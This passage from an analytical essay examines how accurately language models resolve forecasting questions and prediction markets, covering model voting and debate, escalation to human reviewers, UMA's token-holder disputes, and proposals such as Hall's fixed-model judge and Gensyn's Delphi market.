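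The expected gain is the squared difference between the two forecasts, at most 0.0025 per question in this example. Even a gain this small can matter because the scores of leading models are now very close. On FutureSearch's summer 2026 leaderboard of nine agents, six of the eight gaps between adjacent scores are 0.004 or less.

Uneven error rates change forecasts more. Suppose the resolver records NO for 20% of obscure events that happened and YES for 1% of those that didn't. A forecaster who is 90% sure that an agency has quietly published a rule should then report 72% to get the best expected score, but that number would mislead anyone who wants to know whether the rule was published. A model trained on such outcomes would learn to lower its forecasts in the same way, even if nobody intended it.

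Few forecasters could make this adjustment precisely today. The expert in Bosse and colleagues' study found one false YES and one false NO, too few to estimate either error rate. The models in the study gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%, while only about 29% of the questions resolved YES. Most of this gap probably arose because the models' forecasts were too high, not because the resolver missed events. For resolver errors to explain even the smallest model's gap, there would have to be nearly 120 more false NOs than false YESes, or about eight per hundred questions, and the expert's sample gives no sign of that.

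### When the forecaster and the resolver make the same mistake

Adding more questions doesn't correct the scores if the errors favour one forecaster. In Bosse and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro scored best and also ran the three agents that decided most of the outcomes. Opus 4.5 only broke ties. The study doesn't measure how this overlap affected the scores.

Gemini's use as both forecaster and resolver could help it in two ways. It might misread a question's criteria when it makes the forecast, and misread them in the same way when it resolves the question. It might also make a guess about an obscure event when it forecasts, and make the same guess again when its search for the outcome finds nothing. In either case, the forecast and the verdict would agree for a reason unrelated to what happened. The overlap isn't complete, because Gemini based its forecasts on research by GPT-5, while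 the resolvers did their own searches.

The possible size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ to an event that doesn't happen, but the resolver records YES. Compared with the correct outcome, the difference between their squared errors shifts by $2(p_1 - p_2)$ in favour of the higher forecast. If a share $e$ of all outcomes is wrong, and the first forecaster is closer to the wrong outcome by $\delta$ on average, the first forecaster gains:

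$$2e\delta$$

Gemini's lead over GPT-5 was 0.015. If 5% of the outcomes were flipped, Gemini's forecasts on those questions would need to be, on average, 15 percentage points closer to the wrong answers than GPT-5's to account for the whole lead. If 2% were flipped, they would need to be about 38 points closer. A 15-point gap is conceivable, but a 38-point gap would take a remarkable coincidence of errors. Shared mistakes could explain part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

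Bosse and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro came first in all 10,000 of their bootstrap samples, in which they redrew the questions and recalculated the scores, so its lead doesn't depend on a few lucky questions. Resampling can't rule out shared errors, because every sample uses the same recorded outcomes.

Some results count against a strong preference for Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.165 and 0.179, both worse than GPT-5 Mini at 0.155. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,417 of the same questions. An agent running on Opus 4.6 beat one running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.131 to 0.143. But when both models had to rely on research summaries from the original study, Gemini did better, 0.141 to 0.153. Gemini may be better at judging the evidence it is given, or it may interpret questions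 the way the resolver did.

Liptay and colleagues had removed 82 questions from the original set, including any with ambiguous criteria, a risk of incorrect resolution or an outcome that was knowable before the question was posed. Removing them made Gemini 3 Pro's score slightly worse, from 0.134 to 0.138, whereas removing randomly wrong outcomes should have improved it. Allowing for rounding, Gemini must have averaged between 0.05 and 0.08 on the removed questions, far better than on the rest. Either already knowable outcomes, which are easy for everyone, or errors that Gemini shared with the resolver would produce this pattern. GPT-5's score on the same 82 questions would help distinguish these explanations.

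A wrong outcome affects a comparison between two models most when their forecasts are far apart, so people could re-resolve the 150 questions on which Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 differed most. At 13 minutes each, this would take only about 33 hours. Researchers would learn much more about the ranking than from another random sample, in which the two models' forecasts would be similar on most questions.

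Using another company's model as the resolver is cheaper but only partly solves the problem. The three models in Kota's study came from different developers, yet the correlations between their errors were 0.53 to 0.69.

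## Combining several models and passing hard cases to people

Asking several language models to resolve a question and taking the majority answer may correct mistakes that a single model would make. If the models disagree, the program can pass the question to a person. Kota tested both ideas on 1,189 resolved Kalshi questions, using one model each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. All three read the same search results and answered YES or NO, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

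The three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and one from OpenAI. It is unclear which OpenAI model was used, because Kota's text names GPT-5 Nano but the results tables name GPT-4o. This doesn't affect the comparison between methods, but the OpenAI results can't safely be credited to either model.

### What voting added

DeepSeek, the best single model, was right on 980 of the 1,189 questions (82.42%). A simple majority vote was right on 986 (82.93%), and a vote weighted by confidence was right on 992 (83.43%).

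Weighting votes by confidence rarely changes the result, because one model can override the other two only if its confidence exceeds their combined confidence, for example 0.95 against 0.45 and 0.45. Weighting changed eight outcomes, seven of them for the better.

Kota calls the improvement over DeepSeek statistically significant, but the published tests compare only voting with debate and the two kinds of vote with each other. The published error overlaps imply that the majority vote and DeepSeek disagreed on 44 questions. The vote was right on 25 of them and DeepSeek on 19, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven almost half the time. The evidence for the weighted vote is stronger, but even the most favourable reading of the counts falls just short of the usual significance threshold.

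The results also varied by subject. On 311 politics questions, the weighted vote got about ten more right than the best single model. On 80 election questions, it got three fewer, because one model sometimes had the right answer and the other two outvoted it.

Kota compares these results with an earlier 69.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from the same collection, and assumes that Opus could search the web. But Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, describes no search. The prompt addressed the model as an "expert forecaster" and gave it only the question and its description. The 69.3% therefore measures forecasting without research, while Kota's models read search results that could include reports of the outcome. Kota advises caution about the comparison, but the comparison does not show whether voting helps.

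### Why three models gave only one extra point

Voting works well when the voters make unrelated mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 82% of the time, the majority is right whenever all three or exactly two of them are:

$$0.82^3 + 3 \times 0.82^2 \times 0.18 \approx 0.551 + 0.363 = 0.914$$

Kota's models fell about eight points short of this 91% because they tended to fail on the same questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

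The table compares the number of questions that independent errors would produce with the number that follows from Kota's results.

| Models that were wrong | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 656 | 864 |
| One | 432 | 122 |
| Two | 95 | 89 |
| All three | 7 | 114 |

Almost all of the shortfall comes from the last row. The models split two to one in favour of the wrong answer about as often as independent judges would, but all three were wrong on 114 questions, 16 times as many as independent judges would get wrong together. Even a perfect method for choosing among the three answers would get only the other 1,075 questions right, or 90.4%.

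*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states that if all the models fail together on a share $\beta$ of questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than $1-\beta$ of the questions. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. On tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the best single one unless there was a good way to tell which model to trust on each question. So Kota's small gain is probably not just a result of using older models.

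Another way to express the problem is to count how many independent votes a panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses this formula for $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $r$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Kota's average correlation is 0.60, so the three models are worth about 1.4 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above 1/0.60, or about 1.7. Kohli's panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent votes when judging whether one sentence follows from another, and its best member alone did about as well as the whole panel.

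Choosing better models may not stop them from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Some of the correlation in Kota's study comes from its design, because all three models relied on the same search. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, and all three models answered NO. Another was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. The search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models treated the lack of a recorded price as evidence that the index had not reached the threshold. Separate searches might have helped with the first question, and a price feed would have settled the second.

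One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The sources put the cuts at about $625 billion in the House bill and over $200 billion more in the Senate's. All three models identified this but answered NO because no source confirmed that a bill had become law. They had the same evidence and applied the same overly strict standard of proof, so better searching would not necessarily have helped.

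### What happened when the models debated

After the models had answered separately, Kota also gave each one the other two models' answers and reasoning, without names, along with the same sources. The models then answered again, with instructions to change an answer only if they found a specific mistake. The majority answer from this second round was correct on 76.11% of questions, a lower accuracy than any of the models had alone.

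Kota's explanation is that confident wrong answers persuade models that had answered correctly to switch. Suppose the question is whether a governor signed a bill by December 31. An article from January 2 refers to "the new law", but no source reports the signing. Two models correctly infer YES. The third answers NO with 95% confidence, because nothing confirms the signature. After reading this, one of the first two decides it overlooked a gap in the evidence and switches. The majority changes from YES to NO without any new evidence. In arithmetic, a model can check each step of another model's argument, but here the models disagree about how much proof is enough, and the wrong argument can sound as careful as the right one.

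During the debate, models changed 45 correct answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to correct ones, a net loss of only two answers out of 3,567. Persuasion therefore can't explain a fall of almost seven points.

In the first round of the debate, before the three models read each other's arguments, their answers were right 75.9% of the time on average, compared with 82.0% for the same models in the separate voting test. Kota's counts imply that a majority vote after that round would have been right on about 911 questions. The debate ended with 905 right answers and the voting test with 986, so debating accounts for only about six questions of the 81-question gap.

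The prompts may explain much of the rest. Kota describes the debate's first round as identical to the voting test, but the appendix shows different instructions. In the debate, models had to decide "based only on the evidence provided", and a model that followed this strictly might answer NO whenever the sources didn't report the outcome. This is a guess, but Kota could test it by starting a debate from the answers the models gave in the voting test.

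Other experiments suggest that debate adds little. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a simple vote averaged 76.9%, while the best form of debate reached 73.8%. In their mathematical model, debate leaves the expected belief in the correct answer unchanged, because agents move towards their peers' answers, whether right or wrong. Kota's 45 harmful and 43 helpful switches fit this prediction well.

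The effect of debate also depends on the type of question. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten groups of models. Debate lowered the accuracy of all ten on common-sense questions but raised it for six on school mathematics, which supports Kota's point about checkable steps. According to *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate can beat a vote if a minority answer is correct and the system can verify it. A resolver could verify a claim by opening another source, but Kota's models couldn't search again.

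Debate can also hide useful disagreement. On 58 questions, models that had disagreed all gave the same answer after the debate, and 25 of those shared answers were wrong. A program that flags questions when models disagree would no longer flag these questions.

### Passing doubtful questions to people

When the models answer separately, disagreement between them is a strong sign that the majority answer may be wrong. In Kota's voting test, unanimous answers were right 88.3% of the time, but two-to-one majorities were right only 57.8% of the time.

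Confidence helps identify which unanimous answers are more likely to be right. Kota split the questions at the median average confidence of 0.91. Unanimous answers were right 97.87% of the time in the more confident half and 75.42% in the less confident half. On split votes, confidence made almost no difference.

This suggests a rule for *escalation*, or passing a question to human judges. The program resolves a question if the models are unanimous and their average confidence is high, and human judges resolve the rest. The table compares this rule with two looser ones.

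| What the program settles | Questions settled | Settled wrongly | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, by majority vote | 1,189 | 203 | 0 |
| All unanimous answers | 978 | 114 | 211 |
| Unanimous answers with high confidence | 563 | 12 | 626 |

The strictest rule settles 47% of the questions and sends the rest to people, who could correct 191 of the 203 errors. If they made no mistakes, 99.0% of all outcomes would be right. If they were wrong 2% of the time, 97.9% would be right. At the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues measured, people would need about 136 hours, instead of 258 for the full set.

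The middle rule settles another 415 questions automatically and leaves people only 211, but it gets 102 of those 415 wrong. That error rate, about one in four, is far too high for a market.

The 97.87% accuracy may not hold elsewhere. With 12 errors in 563 questions, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 1.1% to 3.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the 1,189 questions come from only 703 separate markets. Kota also set the confidence threshold on the same questions used to measure accuracy. A new model might give a confidence of 0.95 where an older one gave 0.85, so anyone who changes models would have to reset the threshold using questions with known answers.

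### Confident errors that nobody reviews

Under Kota's rule, the 12 wrong answers would lead to payment without human review. They are unanimous and confident, like the 551 correct ones, so they can't be identified from the verdicts. On a platform that resolved 10,000 similar markets, the program would settle about 4,700 and get about 100 of them wrong.

Adding models would remove some of these errors, but far fewer than if the models erred independently. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated a panel that would be unanimously wrong once in 20 million questions if its members erred independently. With an underlying correlation of 0.5, the panel was unanimously wrong about once in 66 questions. In a real panel, Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those 319.

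If people re-resolved a random tenth of the 563 questions, they would spend about 12 hours and expect to find only one of the 12 errors. Such an audit is still worth doing because it shows whether the error rate is rising, but it wouldn't help most of the traders who lost money to a wrong verdict.

Kota suggests letting models answer that the evidence is insufficient. This could have helped with the S&P 500 question, because the models identified their evidence as only forecasts but still had to choose YES or NO. It would have helped less with the Glen Powell question, where ten relevant articles made the evidence look complete.

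Some of the 12 could also be mistakes in the answer key, since Kota relies on Kalshi's outcomes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes six science questions on which four models agreed but were marked wrong. In two cases, the models had given the correct answer in a form the grading program didn't recognise. One person could re-resolve Kota's 12 questions in under three hours.

Bosse and colleagues' resolver has a similar blind spot, although it passes disagreements to Opus 4.5 instead of a person. Of the 1,499 questions, 131 were disputed. Opus agreed with the Gemini majority on 74% of these and overruled it on the other 34 or so. The study doesn't report how often Opus was right, so it is unknown how much adding Opus improved the results.

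Opus reviewed only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed, which helps to explain the missing annulments. It annulled five of them, or 3.8%, close to the 3.9% that Bosse and colleagues estimate for the whole set. If the 1,368 unanimous questions needed annulling about as often, more than 50 of them would be invalid. Running Opus on a random sample of the unanimous questions would test this without any human work.

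### AI proposes, people may dispute

UMA describes its plan for the Optimistic Truth Bot as "AI proposes and humans decide". People would select the bot's answers for review by disputing them, whereas Kota's rule selects answers based on the models' agreement and confidence. Disputes can catch an error even when the models are confident and unanimous, because a trader who stands to lose money has a reason to object.

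The slogan overstates the human role because the AI in effect decides whenever nobody disputes its proposal. With only about 1.5% of proposals disputed, people would actively decide very few questions. The other answers would stand either because someone checked them and found nothing wrong or because nobody checked.

Besides noticing the error in time and posting the bond, typically $750, a challenger has to expect to gain from the dispute. Suppose a trader holds shares that will pay $S$ dollars if the dispute succeeds and nothing otherwise, and thinks it will succeed with probability $q$. Ignoring any reward for winning, disputing is worthwhile if:

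$$qS > (1-q) \times 750$$

A trader who is 90% sure of winning needs a payout of more than $83. If the wording is ambiguous and the chance of winning is only 50%, the payout must exceed $750. Large markets will usually have someone with that much at stake, but a market with a few small bets may not. In a forecasting benchmark, nobody loses money from a wrong resolution, so the organisers would have to pay people to check.

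A more accurate AI also makes checking less rewarding for anyone without a stake in the outcome. If the program settled every question by majority vote, a checker who spent 13 minutes on each would find an error about every 76 minutes. If they checked only the unanimous, high-confidence answers, finding an error would take about ten hours. Few people would keep looking for that long unless someone paid them. UMA's open questions include how to motivate people to challenge the AI's mistakes.

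A trader with money at stake may dispute a correct answer if there is a chance of winning the vote. A Wall Street Journal analysis republished by Mint found that in nearly one in five disputes over the previous year, at least one voter had a bet on the outcome.

UMA has since limited who may propose answers, but anyone can still dispute them, according to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025). Open disputing makes sense for AI proposals too, since the people who know an answer is wrong may not be on any approved list. OpenZeppelin reports that the bond and the time for objections can now vary by request. A platform could lower the bond for small markets, or allow a day instead of two hours for objections to an AI's proposal, though the longer wait would delay payouts.

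A platform could also combine the two approaches by sending Kota's 626 doubtful questions directly to people and opening the other 563 to disputes before paying anyone. Traders would then have to catch only 12 errors, but the models would not help find them.

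## Proposals to let a language model settle prediction markets

UMA's token holders can vote on markets they have bet on, and many traders think this invites abuse. In spring 2026, Garrick Wilhelm of British Columbia bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and voters with 87% of the voting tokens decided that the truce covered Hezbollah. Wilhelm lost the bet and helped start an online forum for the losing side, called "Whale Eaters" after the biggest token holders.

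The Wall Street Journal analysis mentioned earlier, which Mint republished in May 2026, found that in nearly one in five disputes, or more than 300 in a year, at least one voter had a bet in the dispute. The reporters also linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. The ten largest wallets usually cast more than half the votes.

These figures show that voters had conflicts of interest, but not how often a conflict changed a result. They count a voter with a $20 bet and very few tokens the same as one with a large sum at stake. But most voters are anonymous, so the reporters may have missed some conflicts. James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, replied that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He attributed the complaints to a few traders who had lost money.

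One voter, known as Scout, openly defended the practice. He argued that voters without a bet spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, while those with money at stake do proper research. But once a voter has placed a bet, the stake no longer rewards accuracy and instead rewards voting for whichever answer pays.

Polymarket replies that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote, but those contracts can be large. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* puts the value of the contracts that UMA's voters settled in April 2026 at roughly $1 billion. Gensyn runs a rival market that uses AI judges, so it has an interest in making UMA look bad.

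The legal scholars Horst Eidenmüller and Anna-Sophie Hochgürtel raise another objection in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, on Oxford Law Blogs. UMA penalizes minority votes, so the safest vote is the one a voter expects everyone else to cast.

### Hall's proposal

Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who criticised the shutdown market, wants to replace the voters with a language model that nobody can change once trading starts. His proposal, which a16z crypto published in January 2026, works like this:

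1. The market's creator writes the resolution criteria and chooses an exact, dated version of a model, the prompt it will receive and the sources it may use.
2. The platform commits these choices to a blockchain, where traders can inspect them and nobody can quietly alter them.
3. Traders read the whole package before betting. Anyone who dislikes it can stay away.
4. When the market is due to resolve, the chosen model runs with the chosen prompt, reads the permitted sources and gives a verdict.
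5. The contract pays out on that verdict.

Hall's judge would make the final decision, whereas UMA's bot was designed to propose answers that people could dispute. The judge would hold no tokens or bets, and the platform couldn't add a note to the rules halfway through, as Polymarket did in the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale.

Hall accepts that models make mistakes and that people could plant false stories in the permitted sources. He suggests starting with low-stakes contracts to build a track record, and he wants people to decide which models to trust and how to handle obviously wrong verdicts. Letting someone overrule the model could undo much of the proposal, because losing traders would argue that its mistake was obvious and the platform would again have to judge individual cases. But if nobody can overrule it, the market will sometimes pay the wrong side even when the error is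 obvious.

The proposal's publisher has invested in this field. Hall works with a16z's research lab, and a16z crypto led two funding rounds for Gensyn totaling almost $60 million, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026).

### Is it enough for a judge to be predictable?

Hall's main answer to the problem of errors is that a model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable". Traders who know the model's tendencies can account for them in the price.

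Suppose a contract pays $1 if the government imposes a certain tariff by June, which has a 60% chance of happening. The model that settles the contract never reports a tariff that wasn't imposed, but everyone knows that it misses one in ten that were. The fair price is then 54 cents, and a trader who pays it loses nothing on average.

The argument is sound for that trader, but not for everyone who uses the market. A reader who takes the price as the probability of a tariff will underestimate it by six percentage points. An importer who bought the contract as insurance fares worse. If the government imposes the tariff and the model misses it, the importer gets nothing in the situation the contract was meant to cover, and having paid six cents less does little to make up for the lost payout.

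Some traders will also know the model's quirks better than others. Professional traders can run the chosen model on hundreds of old questions to look for patterns, while most people will read only the title and perhaps the rules. Hall expects "sophisticated traders" to account for these quirks, and when they do, they profit at the expense of traders who didn't.

Hall objected to the shutdown market because its price mixed the chance of the event with guesses about how the question would be resolved. Prices in his own markets would have the same fault unless the model was nearly always right.

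### Getting the same answer twice

A predictable judge should at least give the same answer when asked the same question again. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that language models often don't, even with identical settings. The chips that run them do thousands of calculations at once, and these can finish in a different order each time. Because computers round their results, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its reasoning builds on that word. A losing trader could therefore rerun the judge and get the opposite verdict.

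When asked three times about each of the 259 disputed Polymarket markets described earlier, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers on 11, or about 4%. That share is small, but these are the markets where the losing side would be most eager to try again.

Taking the majority of many runs would make the verdict more consistent. If a model answers YES in 60% of its runs on a question, the majority of 21 runs will be YES about 83% of the time, and the majority of 101 runs about 98% of the time. But if the correct answer is NO, using 101 runs instead of one reduces the chance of paying the right people from 40% to about 2%.

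Bankless favours another remedy, a system called EigenAI that makes the model's calculations repeatable. Everyone who runs or checks the model uses the same type of chip, and software forces the calculations into a fixed order. EigenAI's developers reported identical output in all 10,000 test runs. Anyone can challenge a verdict, and independent checkers then rerun the model. If their output differs, the original operator loses a deposit.

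This would catch an operator who secretly used another model or invented the verdict. It works only with identical inputs, so the platform would also have to save the web pages the model read. If the model rates YES and NO as about equally likely, its answer will still be somewhat arbitrary, even if it is the same every time.

### When the contract outlasts the model

For many leading models, only the developer has the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If the developer withdraws the version named in a contract, that version can no longer be used to settle the market. A market on the Cavendish banana question from Metaculus, which runs until the end of 2034, would need one company to keep the same model available for about eight years.

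A creator can avoid this by choosing a model with public weights, since anyone can keep a copy. To reproduce its output exactly with EigenAI's method, people would also have to keep the right type of chip working. Alternatively, the contract could name a successor, such as the developer's next model. But traders can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and if the platform chooses the successor, it regains the discretion that Hall wanted to remove.

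An old model may also misinterpret new events. The training data of a model trained in 2026 won't show who is prime minister in 2030. If a contract is on whether "the prime minister" will resign, the model might reject an accurate report because the name doesn't match the one in its training data. The contract's creator can use the prompt to instruct the model to rely on the sources over its training data, but can't list every change in advance.

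A model named in a contract will also fall behind newer ones. On the 259 disputed markets, the newer models matched UMA's decisions about ten percentage points more often than GPT-4o did. Traders in a long contract tied to GPT-4o would have had to accept its decision even though a better model was available by the time the market closed. Neither withdrawal nor age is much of a problem for markets that last only a few weeks.

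### Venezuela, the suit and the "permanent" peace

Three of Polymarket's best-known disputes show where a fixed model would help. Traders could read the market on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, described earlier, as a bet on who won the most votes or on whom the authorities declared the winner. Both are questions of fact, but official information pointed to Nicolás Maduro and credible reporting pointed to the opposition.

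Hall's procedure would have helped by making the creator choose the sources before anyone bet, though this would have helped human judges just as much. If the creator had allowed both kinds of source without ranking them, the model would have had to pick one, and traders could have found out which only by testing the model.

Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025, which drew more than $200 million in trading. He appeared at a NATO summit in an outfit that the BBC and the *New York Post* described as a suit. The market first resolved YES, but UMA's token holders changed it to NO, although there was almost no disagreement about the facts. According to Gensyn, the argument for NO was that a similar outfit had earlier been ruled not to be a suit.

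Everyone could see the photographs, so the dispute was over the meaning of a word. A judge could reasonably follow the newspapers, a dictionary or the earlier ruling. Hall's argument for predictability is strongest here, because no fact was hidden and a judge could offer little more than a consistent, public standard. Traders could have shown the chosen model pictures of various jackets before betting and seen how it classified them.

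A third dispute, over a market on a "permanent peace deal" between Washington and Tehran with a deadline of June 15, 2026, involved both facts and wording. Under the rules reproduced in *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?*, the agreement had to state explicitly, or in equivalent language, that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, and explicitly temporary agreements didn't count. The two governments could either sign a written agreement or both publicly confirm that they had one.

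The two sides announced a memorandum of understanding just before the deadline. Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* quotes the memorandum's promise of an "immediate and permanent end to military operations", but the memorandum also committed the two sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Critics put the formal signing on June 17, two days after the deadline. Supporters of YES relied instead on the public statements. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that President Trump called the deal complete on June 14 and that Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed it.

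A model could check when each government had spoken and what it had confirmed. If both had clearly confirmed a qualifying deal in time, the late signature wouldn't matter. It is harder to decide whether an agreement can be permanent when it calls for another one within 60 days. The literal wording favours YES if the 60 days were a deadline for the talks, but some critics described them as the length of the ceasefire. The text of the memorandum should have settled that point, but one losing trader complained that no signed document had been published by the deadline. If so, a model run that night would have had to rely on officials' descriptions.

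UMA's voters chose YES. On June 17, while they were still voting and more than 99% of the voting power was behind YES, Trump called the agreement a memorandum and threatened to resume bombing if he didn't like it. By early July he had declared the framework over, according to Frances in *US Iran Prediction Market Odds Hit 97%*. The verdict could still be right, because the rules depended on the terms of the agreement and not on whether the peace lasted. But anyone who used the price to judge the chance of lasting peace would have been badly misled.

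The vote also had the usual conflicts of interest. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* reports that there were 565 participants and that at least three wallets both bet on YES and voted for it. Omer Agniyahu, a trader who lost about $2,300, calculated that the seven largest voters held 50.3% of the voting power and all chose YES. Without those seven, YES would still have had about 98% of the remaining votes, based on the June 17 count. Their own tokens therefore didn't decide the result, though these large holders may have influenced how others voted.

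Traders also spent days betting on how the voters would decide. 杨 points out in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议* that markets stay open while they are disputed. Total trading in the June 15 contract rose from about $66 million early in the dispute to $177 million by the end. A model could have given its verdict within minutes, leaving little time for such bets.

### Fixing the words before trading opens

Since these disputes were largely about wording, a language model might be more useful before a market opens than after it closes. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, a mid-2026 follow-up in Hall's newsletter, tested this idea by having GPT-4.1 grade the rules of about 10,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on ten possible flaws, from 0 (clear) to 3 (severely ambiguous). A statistical model then used the grades to predict which contracts would be disputed.

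Given one disputed contract and one undisputed one, the model picked the disputed one about three times out of four. The flaws that best predicted disputes were a vague central question, uncertainty over which person or thing counted, and no named source. Contracts with the worst grade were 3.4 times as likely to lead to a dispute as those with the best. The grades are useful for deciding which rules to rewrite, but they produce many false alarms. If 1% of the best-graded contracts led to disputes, 3.4% of the worst-graded ones would, and almost 97% would not.

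GPT-4.1 may have memorized some of the famous disputes from its training data, so Hall's team plans to repeat the test on contracts that haven't resolved yet. The link between vague rules and disputes could also arise because events that are hard to judge are hard to write clear rules for.

### Questions about the judge's opinion

Some questions remain subjective however carefully they are worded, such as whether people will generally consider a project a failure. Forecasting platforms mostly avoid such questions because the answer depends on the quirks of whoever judges them. Ozzie Gooen, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, proposed using a standard language-model procedure as the judge. The question would then be whether that procedure, averaged over 20 runs, will rate the project a failure in 2026.

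Gooen's proposal goes further than Hall's because people forecast the model's answer itself. The recorded answer is therefore correct by definition as long as someone runs the procedure properly, whereas the model in Hall's markets can be wrong about what happened. Forecasters could prepare by giving the model invented future news, such as a report that a project had lost half its users, and seeing how it responds.

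Averaging can also settle a market when the runs disagree. If 13 of the 20 runs call the project a failure, a market could pay 65 cents per YES share and 35 cents per NO share. A change in one run would move the payout by five cents, whereas under a majority rule it could move it by the whole dollar. Gooen's later post on "opinion fuzzing", from December 2025, proposes repeated sampling to explore and reduce the variation in models' judgments.

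Most people care whether a project failed rather than what a particular model thinks of it, so the model's opinion is useful only if it usually matches that of informed people. Researchers could test this by having a panel judge a few hundred past projects and comparing its answers with the model's. If the answers agreed closely, platforms could ask whether a policy succeeded, whether research was good or whether a decision was fair. Platforms now tend to replace such questions with narrower ones about things that are easier to count. Gooen's institute announced in June 2026 that it was moving into maintenance mode, so someone else may have to run the test.

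### A model's verdict with a difficult appeal

Gensyn proposes a compromise for factual questions. A fixed language model gives the first answer, and token holders can overturn it, but only with a supermajority. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error rate and $\alpha$ the share of votes needed to overturn its answer. An attacker needs a share of $\alpha$ to overturn a correct answer, but only about $1-\alpha$ to stop honest voters from correcting a wrong one. Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability by the worse of the two cases:

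$$\delta = \max\{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha),\ \varepsilon\alpha\}$$

Raising the threshold makes the first attack harder and the second easier. The best balance is at $\alpha = 1-\varepsilon$. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, that means a 95% threshold, which gives a vulnerability of 0.0475. A simple majority gives 0.475, ten times as much.

The formula assumes that an attack gets easier in proportion to the number of votes the attackers don't need, but in practice the outcome depends on how many tokens they hold. The table applies both thresholds to Agniyahu's figures for the Iran vote, assuming that the large holders wanted a false outcome and everyone else voted honestly.

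| Attackers | Share of votes | Simple majority | 95% needed to overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest voter | 16.7% | Can't change the outcome | Can protect a wrong answer |
| Five largest | 41.7% | Can't change the outcome | Can protect a wrong answer |
| Seven largest | 50.3% | Can force any outcome | Can protect a wrong answer |

Gensyn's rule is much safer than a simple majority against a group with more than half the votes, which could force a wrong result only in the 5% of cases where the model is wrong. It is worse against a single large holder, because anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can block a correction. Lowering the threshold to 80% would stop the largest voter from blocking a correction alone, but the five largest could still do so together.

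Gensyn also assumes in its analysis that each question has a true answer. The company thinks clearer contracts are the best way to deal with ambiguity, and it admits that it isn't obvious what "ground truth" would mean for the question of whether Zelensky wore a suit.

### A market that already pays on a model's verdict

In April 2026, Gensyn launched its own market, Delphi, which follows much of Hall's plan. The creator of each market chooses a model and writes its prompt, and the model's verdict determines who gets paid. Gensyn can hide a market from its app but can't rewrite the contract after launch.

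Gensyn's *Building Delphi* describes two main ways to settle a market. The creator can choose a hosted commercial model, which is fast, or a model with public weights, which is slower but runs in software that lets anyone repeat the calculation and get the same output. Only the second option lets traders check the result themselves, and the check confirms that the model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, not that the answer is correct.

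Gensyn acknowledges that its judge can make mistakes but argues that each one can be traced to a particular prompt, model and run. During testing, it found that vague prompts were the easiest way to get a wrong settlement. It now gives market creators templates for subjects such as sports and politics, with space for definitions, sources and edge cases. Gensyn has not published an error rate for Delphi, so Delphi's first months offer little evidence on whether AI judges are accurate enough.

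Delphi also creates a new conflict of interest, because the creator of a market chooses the judge and writes its instructions, but also puts in the first money and keeps a position. Creators have a reason to build a good reputation, since they earn 1.5% of the trading volume if the market settles successfully, and traders can read the prompt before they bet. But a gap in a prompt is harder to notice than a biased instruction. In a market like the one on Strategy's bitcoin sale, a creator could test how the model decides when the prompt doesn't say whether late disclosures count, then leave that rule out.

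## How automated resolution can be manipulated

People who bet on a market, as well as its creator, can manipulate how it resolves. Before the market pays out, an event has to happen, a source has to record it, and a resolver has to find the record and apply the criteria. A bettor can interfere at any of these steps, and replacing the human resolver with an automated one changes only some of them.

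### Moving the price that settles the bet

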